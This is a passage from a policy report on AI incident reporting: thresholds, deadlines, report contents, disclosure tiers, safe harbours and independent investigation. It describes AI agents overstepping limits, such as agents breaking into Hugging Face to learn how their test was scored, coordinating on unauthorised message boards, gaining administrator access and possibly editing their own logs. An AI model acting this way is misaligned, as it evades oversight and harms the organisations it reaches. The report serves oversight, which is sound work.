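| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No established link to AI |
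| Israel's army reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military system |
| OpenAI did not tell police about violent chats with a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI | Escalate | Pattern of severe harm |
| A related Russian network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern of severe harm |

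The exposed database shows why near misses matter. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The tokens would have let them take over other people's agents, some of which could make payments. The platform closed the gap within hours, so the actual harm rated only 2 or 3. But criminals could have done far more damage, and other platforms may have the same weakness.

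These results show that officials could use the framework but are weak evidence that it gives the right answers. Its designers chose and scored the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. Unlike in Edelstein and colleagues' test of the health regulations, no separate experts judged the cases. The last case in the table is part of the one before it, so the framework escalated about four separate episodes.

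The ricin case is the hardest to classify. The suspect was a doctor who already knew about poisons, and nothing public shows that he used AI. If investigators found that a chatbot had helped him make ricin, the framework would call for immediate escalation. The evidence would be in his chat history, which only the police or an AI company would have. Since nobody knows whether AI was involved, the first question seems to require keeping the case open. Gomez and colleagues discarded it, but they ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. Such cases do need one, because otherwise a country might hear nothing about the most dangerous kind of misuse until a court case revealed it.

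The military case may have been the most serious of the ten. It reportedly involved 37,000 potential targets, with about 20 seconds of human review for each, though Israel disputes this. Excluding military AI probably makes governments more willing to accept a reporting system, but a flaw could then kill people in a war without anyone warning the hospitals or airlines that use similar software. The researchers suggest at least recording such cases and referring them to a defence body.

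### When a law waits for harm

Gomez and colleagues also used the test to identify four patterns in existing rules that keep incidents hidden. In one, a law may require a report only after harm is confirmed, even though the company that must report cannot see the harm.

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that could help design a weapon. The developer may discover the theft within a day, but it will probably never learn what the thieves do with the model. The people who could recognize the harm, such as doctors and police, will not know about the theft. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only if it leads to death or injury, perhaps years later and on another continent. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) points out that it may then be too late to intervene.

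The researchers would require a warning before any harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without a warning, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. This rule seems right for stolen model weights and for agents outside their developer's control. It would be a poor rule for every model failure, because developers can describe almost any failure as the possible start of a disaster.

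### When small incidents add up

Rules that judge each event separately miss harm that builds up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One such image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but millions would rate 4 or 5. SB 53 provides no way to add them together, because it defines a catastrophe as the result of "a single incident".

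The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, requires firms to combine incidents that share a root cause over a rolling six-month period. Suppose a faulty update causes three outages at a bank in one spring, each lasting nine hours and affecting 40,000 different customers. No single outage reaches DORA's thresholds of 100,000 customers or 24 hours, but together they affect 120,000 customers and last 27 hours, so the bank must treat them as a major incident.

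For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents by three kinds of cause, each with its own period:

- A technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, links incidents within about 30 days.
- A shared context, such as the design of companion chatbots, links them within about 60 days.
- A shared behaviour that appears in different models, such as flattering users, links them within about 90 days.

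These periods look short. An official who treated the common cause of Anthropic's visa applications as technical would have stopped counting the one from May before the rest followed in August. The researchers noticed a similar weakness when looking at the Russian campaign. The chain breaks if too much time passes between two incidents, and the framework has no way to reopen it when new evidence appears. DORA's six months would be safer, though a longer period also makes more unrelated failures look like a pattern.

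A bank can find repeated faults in its own records, but an AI developer cannot see when its competitors' models are failing in the same way as its own. Someone would have to collect reports from several companies to notice the pattern. Those reports would not have been enough in the Russian case, because intelligence services and journalists made the connection from evidence that no AI company had.

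### When nobody can measure the threshold

Before a company could program its monitoring software to look for an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", its lawyers would have to list all those obligations, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach that show up in the company's data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is easier to understand but no easier to detect, because a developer rarely learns what happened to a user after the conversation ended.

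California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is clear, but it excludes many harmful incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims but comes nowhere near 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

DORA is again a possible model. An incident at a financial firm is "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses several measurable limits. The limits include affecting 10% of users or 100,000 customers, lasting 24 hours, reaching two EU countries and causing €100,000 in losses. Staff can check most of these on the first day. But these limits work because banks have decades of experience with outages. An AI agent that escaped from its test environment might affect no customers and cause no financial losses, yet still be more alarming than most failures at banks. For control incidents,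 it would make more sense to measure what the agent did, such as how many outside systems it entered and how long it ran before anyone could stop it.

### When the harm never stops

The fourth pattern is harm without a beginning or an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental-health emergency such as psychosis or mania. That is around 500,000 people. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in about one in 50 to 70. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

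Neither figure proves that a chatbot caused the harm, since some of these people would have been ill anyway. But if officials treated such figures as an incident, it would affect every country and never end. They would have to either escalate it permanently, which would give nobody any useful information, or ignore it.

Gomez and colleagues suggest tolerance-based monitoring, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every day and raises the alarm only when losses exceed a set level. For AI, companies and governments would agree on what to count, measure it continuously, and then set a limit.

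Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, 0.07% of whom show signs of a crisis, and a regulator requires a report if the rate exceeds 0.08%. If the rate jumps to 0.10% after an update, the number of people affected rises from 490,000 to 700,000 and the company has to report it. If the chatbot instead gains 100 million users and the rate stays the same, the number rises to 560,000 and the company doesn't have to report it. A limit on the rate is reasonable for detecting a faulty update, but less so for the health services that have to look after the extra 70,000 people, so they might want a limit on the number as well.

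The limit also has to stay fixed. Suppose companies must report any increase of more than 10% over the previous year. A rate that grows by 9% every year would never exceed the limit, but it would double in eight years.

Nobody is ready to run such a system yet. OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things and publish occasional studies rather than continuous figures. Until governments set a limit, each company decides how much harm is normal. Setting a limit would be politically difficult, because a government would have to say openly that it accepts 490,000 people in distress but would object to more than 560,000.

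### How high to set the threshold

All four remedies would produce more reports, and too many can be as harmful as too few. When a law punishes companies for failing to report, their lawyers will advise them to report even incidents they are unsure about, which makes the important cases harder to find.

Regulators currently receive too few incident reports. A regulator who relied on the reports required by the American state laws would know almost nothing about the breakouts of 2026. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

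A warning is worth sending if the probability that the danger is real is greater than the cost of the warning divided by the damage it would prevent. Suppose an urgent warning costs $200,000, mostly in the time of officials in dozens of countries, and a correct one prevents $10 million of damage. Governments should then send it if the chance of real danger is above 2%.

In practice they should wait for somewhat stronger evidence. At exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 warnings would be false, and officials would soon stop acting on them. If half of the officials ignored each warning, a warning would prevent only $5 million of damage, and the threshold would rise to 4%. For a catastrophe, B is so large that almost any credible sign would justify a warning. That is a good argument for having a list of emergencies, such as stolen weights, but the list should be short because officials can tire of warnings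 about catastrophes too.

### Whether one threshold can serve both purposes

The same calculation gives a much lower threshold for a system that learns from incidents. Suppose an analyst's time costs $1,000 per report, and a useful report eventually prevents $1 million of damage. A report is then worth having if it has more than a 0.1% chance of being useful. An event with a 1% chance of revealing a real danger should therefore go to the analysts, but it should not trigger an emergency alert to forty governments. These amounts are invented, but reading a report will always cost much less than an international emergency response, so the threshold for reporting an incident should be far lower than the threshold for alerting other countries.

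The EU is trying to serve four purposes with one requirement to report serious incidents. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) lists these as identifying harmful patterns early, making companies accountable, letting authorities take corrective measures in time, and building public trust. A threshold based on death and serious harm may suit accountability, but it is much too high for finding patterns early.

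Older reporting systems, such as NASA's for pilots and the WHO's for outbreaks, set a low threshold for collecting reports and a much higher one for sending warnings. Hennis sees the beginnings of this in the Code of Practice, under which developers must consider near misses but have to report only serious incidents. Unlike in the older systems, though, reports of near misses stay inside each company, so nobody can compare them across developers.

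The two thresholds should apply to the same set of records. Officials can tell whether an incident belongs to a pattern only if someone has kept records of earlier near misses, including those that seemed unimportant. In the grid example, the best evidence that the first blackout was not an accident is the cancelled command, which an alert system with only its own high threshold would not have recorded.

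With two thresholds, an official has to decide which reports go abroad, and may be slow or may not want to embarrass a company their government backs. Countries can limit this discretion by agreeing on a list of emergencies they must always report abroad, and by letting any country that receives a report ask for it to be sent to the others.

Officials also have to be able to decide on the first day, when most of the facts are missing. When Hugging Face announced its breach, no developer had confirmed that it could shut the agents down, so officials applying the third question strictly would have escalated immediately. Once OpenAI had identified the agents as its own and could stop them, the same breach would probably have justified only the milder alert. Both decisions would have been correct at the time. Officials will be more willing to send a warning early if they can downgrade it a few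 days later without anyone treating the first warning as a mistake.

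## What an incident report would contain and when it would be due

An official who must judge an incident on its first day has little to go on except the report, so the form's questions matter. The nearest thing to an international form is the OECD's common reporting framework of early 2025. To build it, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten appear in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 fill gaps.

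| Group | Questions | Mandatory ones |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the incident | 9 | Title, description, the AI system's part in it, who is reporting, supporting material |
| Harm | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 3 | None |
| Economic context | 4 | None |
| Training data | 1 | None |
| AI model | 3 | None |
| Task and autonomy | 2 | None |
| Other information | 3 | None |

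No country has to use the form. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, an entry in its AI policy database, describes it as active and non-binding, and Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it. California and New York passed their laws later and require far fewer items. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a Californian report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

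### What the form leaves out

The OECD wanted anyone to be able to report an incident, including a bystander who knows only that something went wrong. This is why the seven mandatory questions don't include the date, the country, or the name and version of the AI system. But a complete report on the grid example could therefore leave out which agent caused the blackout.

The form has other gaps that matter more for AI agents. It has an optional question about how much autonomy the system had, with answers from "no-action autonomy" to "high-action autonomy", but no question about what the agent had permission to do. The grid agent might get the same autonomy rating with or without permission to disconnect substations, although it could black out a town only with that permission. Another optional question is about what action someone has taken. One of the answers is "ceasing", which could mean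 that one customer has switched the agent off while it keeps running in five other countries.

Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more questions mandatory, and suggest that extra guidelines could ask people with privileged access about causes and countermeasures. For a frontier model, the developer should at least have to state:

- the exact version of the model and of the software around it
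- which tools and permissions the agent had
- which safeguards were switched on, and which of them failed
- whether any copy is still running, where, and who can stop it
- whether the incident happened in training, in a test, inside the company or at a customer's.

A bystander could not answer most of these questions. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends separate channels for mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, with the contents of the mandatory reports guiding the other two. A short common form with an extra page for developers would fit that plan.

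### Evidence to keep

The quality of an incident report depends on the records behind it. As Hoefer describes, the American guidance of October 2026 calls for developers to provide tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report.

Logs need protection from the agent as well as from employees who might want to hide a mistake. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them, and an agent that can do that might be able to edit its own logs. One common defence gives each log entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 501's, which reveals the change. An outside organisation should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint,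 because otherwise an intruder could hide the change by recalculating every fingerprint from the altered entry onward.

To reconstruct the agent's actions, investigators need its instructions, every command it gave and every reply it received, in order. They will usually also want to rerun the task. Since an agent may behave differently each time, one replay proves little. If a fault appears in 3% of attempts, ten replays have only a 26% chance of showing it, while a hundred have a 95% chance. The developer therefore has to preserve a working copy of the exact version of the agent, along with its tools and permissions.

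Finding the root cause can take weeks, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies. The guidebook recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it is used, so that staff know what to do with the system while they look for the cause. It also recommends chain-of-custody instructions for recording who has held each piece of evidence. The after-action report then sets out what failed and what the company has changed. Under the American guidance, developers should check and strengthen their containment before they let the agents resume.

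Companies must also keep their logs for longer than it takes to notice an incident. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days might have nothing left to examine by the time it noticed something like the Medicare breach. The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

All of this is voluntary in the United States, and the methods are young. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's term for advanced AI.)

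### When reports are due

| Rule | When the clock starts | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | No deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | The company becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The first report may be incomplete; no deadline for the rest |
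| EU Code of Practice | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for others | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No deadline |
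| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No deadline |

The 72-hour rule is one of the main differences between New York's law and California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out. New York allows a fifth of the time California does, but how much stricter that is in practice depends on when the clock starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, which counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

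Suppose an engineer notices a strange log entry on 1 March, and the company's lawyers decide on 22 March that it amounts to a critical safety incident. In New York, the report would be due by 25 March. If California counted from the log entry, its report would be due on 16 March, but the company would no doubt argue that it had "discovered" the incident only on 22 March. Companies would find it harder to delay reports under either law if it also limited the time for assessment, as the health regulations do by giving countries 48 hours to assess urgent reports.

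### The three clocks

Hoefer observes that the false tip to the Philadelphia police involved at least three different time intervals. The useful intervals for an incident system are from the event to its detection, from detection to the first notification, and from that notification to the full report. Almost all legal deadlines apply to the second interval.

The Medicare breach shows how little such a deadline can do alone. OpenAI took 83 days to write to the Australian government, and up to 54 of those had passed before it recorded the breach. A 15-day deadline, counted from when it recorded the breach, would have cut the total to 69 days. A 72-hour deadline would have cut it to 57, which is still a reduction of less than a third.

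A law can't make a company notice an incident within a week, but it can require the company to monitor for incidents and report how long it took to notice them. In its *Information security manual* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to record both the date a cyber incident occurred and the date they discovered it. The OECD's form has a field only for the date of the first known occurrence, and filling it in is optional. If AI developers had to give both dates, regulators could see which of them regularly took two months to find their agents' misbehaviour, and could ask them why.

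The third deadline needs to be longer, because investigators who must name a cause within a week will often name the wrong one. But without a deadline, other countries may never receive more than the first few lines. The Code of Practice comes closest to a sensible schedule, but its 60-day limit for the final report begins only once the company has resolved the incident. A company that never considers an incident resolved must keep sending updates but never has to send a final report.

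The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a simpler timetable, with an early warning due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. A reporting system for AI incidents could use the same timetable.

### A sample report in three stages

Suppose the company that sells the agent in the grid example had followed this timetable after the forty-minute blackout. The six countries are A to F, and the blackout happened in B.

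> **First alert, 3 March, 06:00 UTC.** At 01:10 UTC, an AI agent that plans grid maintenance disconnected a substation in Country B without being told to. A district lost power for 40 minutes. We know of no injuries. The system is Agent X, version 4.1, which is in use in Countries A to F. The operator in B has stopped it, but operators in the other five countries are still running it. We don't know the cause and have not ruled out an attack. Operators should immediately withdraw the agent's permission to disconnect substations and search their logs for similar commands, including cancelled ones. They can keep using the agent to plan repairs. We will send the next update by 6 March, 06:00 UTC.

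An operator in Country C could act on this alert within minutes, and the patient on the ventilator there would not have died. Companies must be allowed to list the cause as "unknown" in the alert, or they will delay it until they have a better answer. Similarly, according to the governor's memo, New York's law lets a developer describe the limits of what it knows when an unaffiliated company has modified its model.

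> **Update, 6 March, 06:00 UTC.** We have found no sign of an attack. Our logs show that the agent read an order to inspect the substation as an order to isolate it. The operator in Country A has found a similar command from 2 February. An engineer cancelled it, so nobody lost power. Country D uses version 4.0, not 4.1 as we reported earlier. Version 4.0 has the same fault. Operators in A, C, D and E have withdrawn the permission. F has not replied. We have preserved the logs and a working copy of both versions. We will send our final account by 6 April.

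The February near miss has surfaced only because the alert asked operators to look for cancelled commands.

> **Final account, 2 April**
>
> The event occurred at 01:10 on 3 March. We detected it at 01:25 and sent the first alert at 06:00. It happened because both work orders contained an abbreviation that some power companies use for "inspect" and others for "isolate". We replayed the order from Country B 1,000 times, and the agent chose the wrong meaning 31 times. Our safeguards failed because we had given every copy of the agent permission to disconnect substations, which no customer needed, and no rule required an engineer to approve such a command. In Country A an engineer happened to be watching. We have removed the permission from all copies, and an engineer must now approve any command that would cut power. We still don't know why the agent usually reads the abbreviation correctly.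 Other agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

### Who sees which details

Not everyone should receive the full report. States at risk need to know what to switch off. A confidential technical group of a few specialists trusted by the participating governments needs enough detail to check the cause and look for the same fault elsewhere. The public needs to know what happened and whether it is over.

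| Information | States at risk | Confidential technical group | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, when and where | At once | At once | Within days, without the exact site |
| Name and version of the system | At once | At once | Once operators have had time to act |
| Protective steps | At once | At once | At once if ordinary users must act |
| Permissions and failed safeguards | What operators must change | In full | Summary in the final account |
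| Wording that triggers the fault, and steps to reproduce it | No, unless an operator needs them to test its own copy | In full | After a repair, if at all |
| Logs | No | Relevant extracts, without personal data | No |
| Cause | Short description | In full | Summary in the final account |
| Operators that have not yet acted | Only the state concerned | Yes | No |

Cybersecurity agencies already label documents this way. Under their Traffic Light Protocol, red means only the named recipients may see a document, amber lets them share it with people in their organisation and clients who need to know, green allows a wider community, and clear means anyone may pass it on. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their own guidance "clear". An incident report could carry a different label on each part, so that a ministry could forward the protective steps to every power company without asking permission. The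 labels depend on good faith, since the protocol has no penalty for ignoring them.

California plans to tell the public much less. Its emergency office will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These may be useful to researchers, but they will come too late for people to protect themselves from the incidents they describe.

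### When the same detail helps an attacker

The OECD's form has an optional field for "steps to reproduce the incident". A power company in Country E could use those steps to check whether its own agent has the fault, but a saboteur could use them to write a work order that makes the agent disconnect a substation. Rewording the steps doesn't solve this, because the company and the saboteur need the same abbreviation.

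Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty, because a developer's rivals could learn from a candid report too. (The report may also help someone suing the company, which legal protection would have to address.) But rivals do not always need the details. The technical group could give every developer the ambiguous work order and ask each one to replay it a thousand times on its own agent. The group would then learn whether the fault was widespread without anyone having to hand over logs.

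Releasing information in stages eases the conflict by giving defenders a head start. Software researchers have done this for years. They tell the manufacturer about a flaw privately, commonly allow 90 days for a repair, and then publish. In the grid example, operators would hear within hours which permission to withdraw, and the abbreviation could stay confidential until the agent could no longer do harm.

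It also makes sense to share the dangerous details with few recipients. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them in the first week, the chance of at least one leak is 5% with five recipients and 33% with forty. The advice to withdraw a permission can go to many more people, because leaking it does much less damage.

The head start helps only if the weakness can be repaired. If it lies in the weights of an open model, there may never be a safe date to publish. Even without the abbreviation, an attacker who saw the first alert could look for an operator that had not yet acted. If Country F were at war with Country B, B's government might not want F to receive the alert, though patients in F's hospitals would need it as much as patients elsewhere.

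A careless developer can also use secrecy to hide its mistakes by claiming that an embarrassing fact is too dangerous to disclose. Outsiders cannot check that claim without seeing the fact. The technical group should therefore decide what to withhold, and each decision should expire after perhaps six months unless the group renews it. Governments and the public would still have to trust a few specialists, some of whom will probably have worked for the companies whose reports they read.

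## Confidentiality, legal protection and independent investigation

A technical group can protect the details of an incident report only if the developer files one. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it wrote to Australia, where nobody had noticed the breach. A company in that position can weigh what it would lose by reporting against what it would lose if it were caught staying silent.

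### What a developer stands to lose

A developer that reports an incident can face investigations even if it broke no reporting law. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, report that the Hugging Face breach prompted inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. OpenAI had little hope of staying anonymous, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. But a developer whose agent left fewer traces might see those inquiries and decide not to report the incident.

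Let R be the cost of reporting, S the cost if someone uncovers a hidden incident, and p the chance that someone does. A company that cares only about money will report when

R < p × S.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test, and only the developer knows. The developer expects that reporting the incident would cost it $40 million, made up of a $10 million fine and $30 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it hides the incident, it has a 20% chance of being found out and losing $150 million. That is an expected cost of $30 million, so the developer keeps quiet.

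A safe harbour could remove the fine and keep the report itself out of court. This might cut the cost of reporting to $15 million, and the developer would then report. Even without a safe harbour, the developer would report if better outside detection doubled the chance of discovery to 40%, because the expected cost of hiding the incident would then be $60 million.

The developer's third option is never to search the logs. Suppose it then loses only $60 million if an outsider discovers the incident, because it can truthfully say that it hid nothing.

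| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | Search and report | Search and hide | Never search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour, 20% chance of discovery | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe harbour, 20% chance | 15 | 30 | 12 |
| No safe harbour, 40% chance | 40 | 60 | 24 |
| Safe harbour, 40% chance | 15 | 60 | 24 |

Either change persuades a developer to report an incident it has already found, but in this example both are needed to make searching for incidents worthwhile. Heavier penalties for concealment don't encourage searching, because a company that never looks has nothing to conceal. A duty to monitor does help, and a regulator doesn't have to wait for an incident to check whether a company searches its logs.

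*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests another incentive. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. If good faith required searching the logs, a company that chose not to search them would lose money even if nobody ever discovered an incident.

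Companies consider more than money when deciding whether to disclose an incident. Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip although the police had filed it as spam and would probably never have traced it. It may have wanted to keep the trust of governments and its own staff, or thought disclosure was right. Still, legal risk seems to matter. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

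### Design choices for learning and for accountability

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power and dams. Most of the choices they describe favour either learning or accountability.

| Choice | Suits learning | Suits accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | Voluntary, especially for near misses | Mandatory, usually for severe harm |
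| Who knows the reporter's identity? | Only the recipient, who removes names before sharing | The regulator, and sometimes the public |
| Who receives the report? | A body that cannot punish | A regulator |
| What encourages reporting? | Limits on liability | Penalties for not reporting |
| What happens next? | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders and fines |

A member of the public or an employee who had no part in the failure may, however, need anonymity to report a company to its regulator. But anonymous reports are harder to follow up, because investigators cannot ask the reporter questions.

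Mandatory reporting can change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some of the laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13%.

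Voluntary reporting depends on companies choosing to take part. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, modelled on its system for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Labour unions help run some of the aviation programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. The aviation regulator's close cooperation with the industry could also turn into regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

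A regulator may not want many reports, since they can make its work look bad. This is another reason to have near misses reported to a separate body.

Separate channels make it harder to spot patterns. In the grid example, the report of the cancelled command would go to one office and the report of the blackout to another. Governments could solve this by having the regulator pass every mandatory report to the learning body, which would keep voluntary reports to itself except when they revealed an emergency.

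### What GovAI recommends

GovAI's brief of September 2026 proposes seven changes to the European and American state rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
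6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second change matters because a regime that covers only incidents after a model's deployment could miss the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) has this limit, though it would make reporting a legal duty because frontier AI can threaten national security.

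GovAI argues for independent investigations because voluntary ones have produced concrete lessons but, with their limited scope, left important questions open. EU law requires neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds a similar gap in American state laws, which require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep.

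A duty to investigate could achieve little without a duty to preserve data. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes deliberately keep fewer records because they fear that opponents will use them in court. A safe harbour reduces that fear, and a list of required records makes it harder for firms to keep too few. Repairs also need follow-up, because a developer can write an excellent report and change nothing, while its competitors run agents with the same fault.

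GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours. This seems wise because nobody knows how much more candid they would make AI companies, and a government can end a trial more easily than repeal a permanent protection.

### Would a safe harbour protect negligence?

Legal protection for companies that report incidents could let careless ones escape the consequences. If the company in the grid example could avoid liability by filing a prompt report, the dead patient's family would get no compensation, and the company would have less reason to prevent another blackout.

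One option is to stop reports from being used as evidence while still allowing penalties for the conduct they describe. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, nobody could use materials created only to prepare a report as evidence against the developer in civil, criminal or administrative cases. The Secretary could still investigate, demand documents and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. If a missing report counted as a continuing violation, hiding an incident for 90 days could cost the developer up to $180 million.

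Under such a rule, the family could not quote the final account, in which the company admits that no customer needed the agent's permission to disconnect substations. Their lawyers could still demand the agent's settings, the engineers' emails and the logs, all of which existed before the report. They would have to prove the negligence themselves, but the company could not withhold this evidence by including it in its report.

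A law that keeps only the report itself out of court gives a company limited protection, because opponents can use a published report to work out which emails to ask for. A cautious lawyer might still advise the company to say as little as possible. The law could also forbid the use of any evidence that someone found through the report. But a company could then protect its worst secrets by mentioning them in the report, because opponents would have to prove that they had learned of each one some other way.

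A second reply is to exclude recklessness and concealment from protection, much as NASA's promise to pilots excludes crimes and accidents. A company would lose its protection if it ignored three warnings from its engineers or edited its logs, but not if it missed an unusual fault. But a company has to decide whether to report before anyone has ruled on whether it was reckless. Clear examples would help, as would a fixed deadline for reporting, since it is easier to show that a company waited two months than that it was reckless.

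The two replies work well together for serious incidents. There is less to object to with near misses, because they leave no victim to compensate. Wei and Heim also find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

### What the Hugging Face inquiry left out

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that outsiders can learn a lot when a company cooperates, but that this depends heavily on what the company agrees to. No law required OpenAI to let in outside investigators, as the newsletter Platformer points out, but it invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

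Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The company planned a two-day visit and twice invited them back, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

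The extra visits improved the investigation. The investigators started with about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They ended with about 1,300, covering the great majority of the agents that had coordinated through an improvised message board. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Until the third visit, the investigators had mistaken the name of one of the leading agents for a phase of a project.

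OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They left out several that a regulator or another developer would want answered:

| Left out of the inquiry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How the behaviour arose in training | Other developers may be training their models in the same way |
| Whether it belonged to a wider pattern | Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May |
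| What the agents did after 13 July | They went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems |
| How well the safeguards worked | The same weakness could let other agents out |
| OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs | Outsiders need to know whether the repairs will work |

The 13 July cut-off also made the evidence less certain. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered it, but had no records from those last days to check.

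OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. In return, the investigators could describe the scope of their work and publish a statement on whether the company had cut anything important. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

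The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They admit that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Any investigator who needs a company's invitation to examine the next incident will feel the same pressure.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, but critics did not think it filled the gaps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found little in it about decision-making or safety culture. CyberScoop reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who leads the Senate inquiry, accused the company of withholding important details. Nguyen and colleagues argue more broadly that investigators who concentrate on the behaviour of a "rogue" model, and not on how managers designed its environment,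 may end up building the company's defence.

### How an independent investigation could work

An independent body should be able to open an investigation itself, without the developer's consent. LawAI researchers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena have called for a new US federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams. A government could base the trigger for an investigation on what an AI agent did, such as entering outside systems or continuing to run after someone tried to stop it. The body should also be free to investigate near misses.

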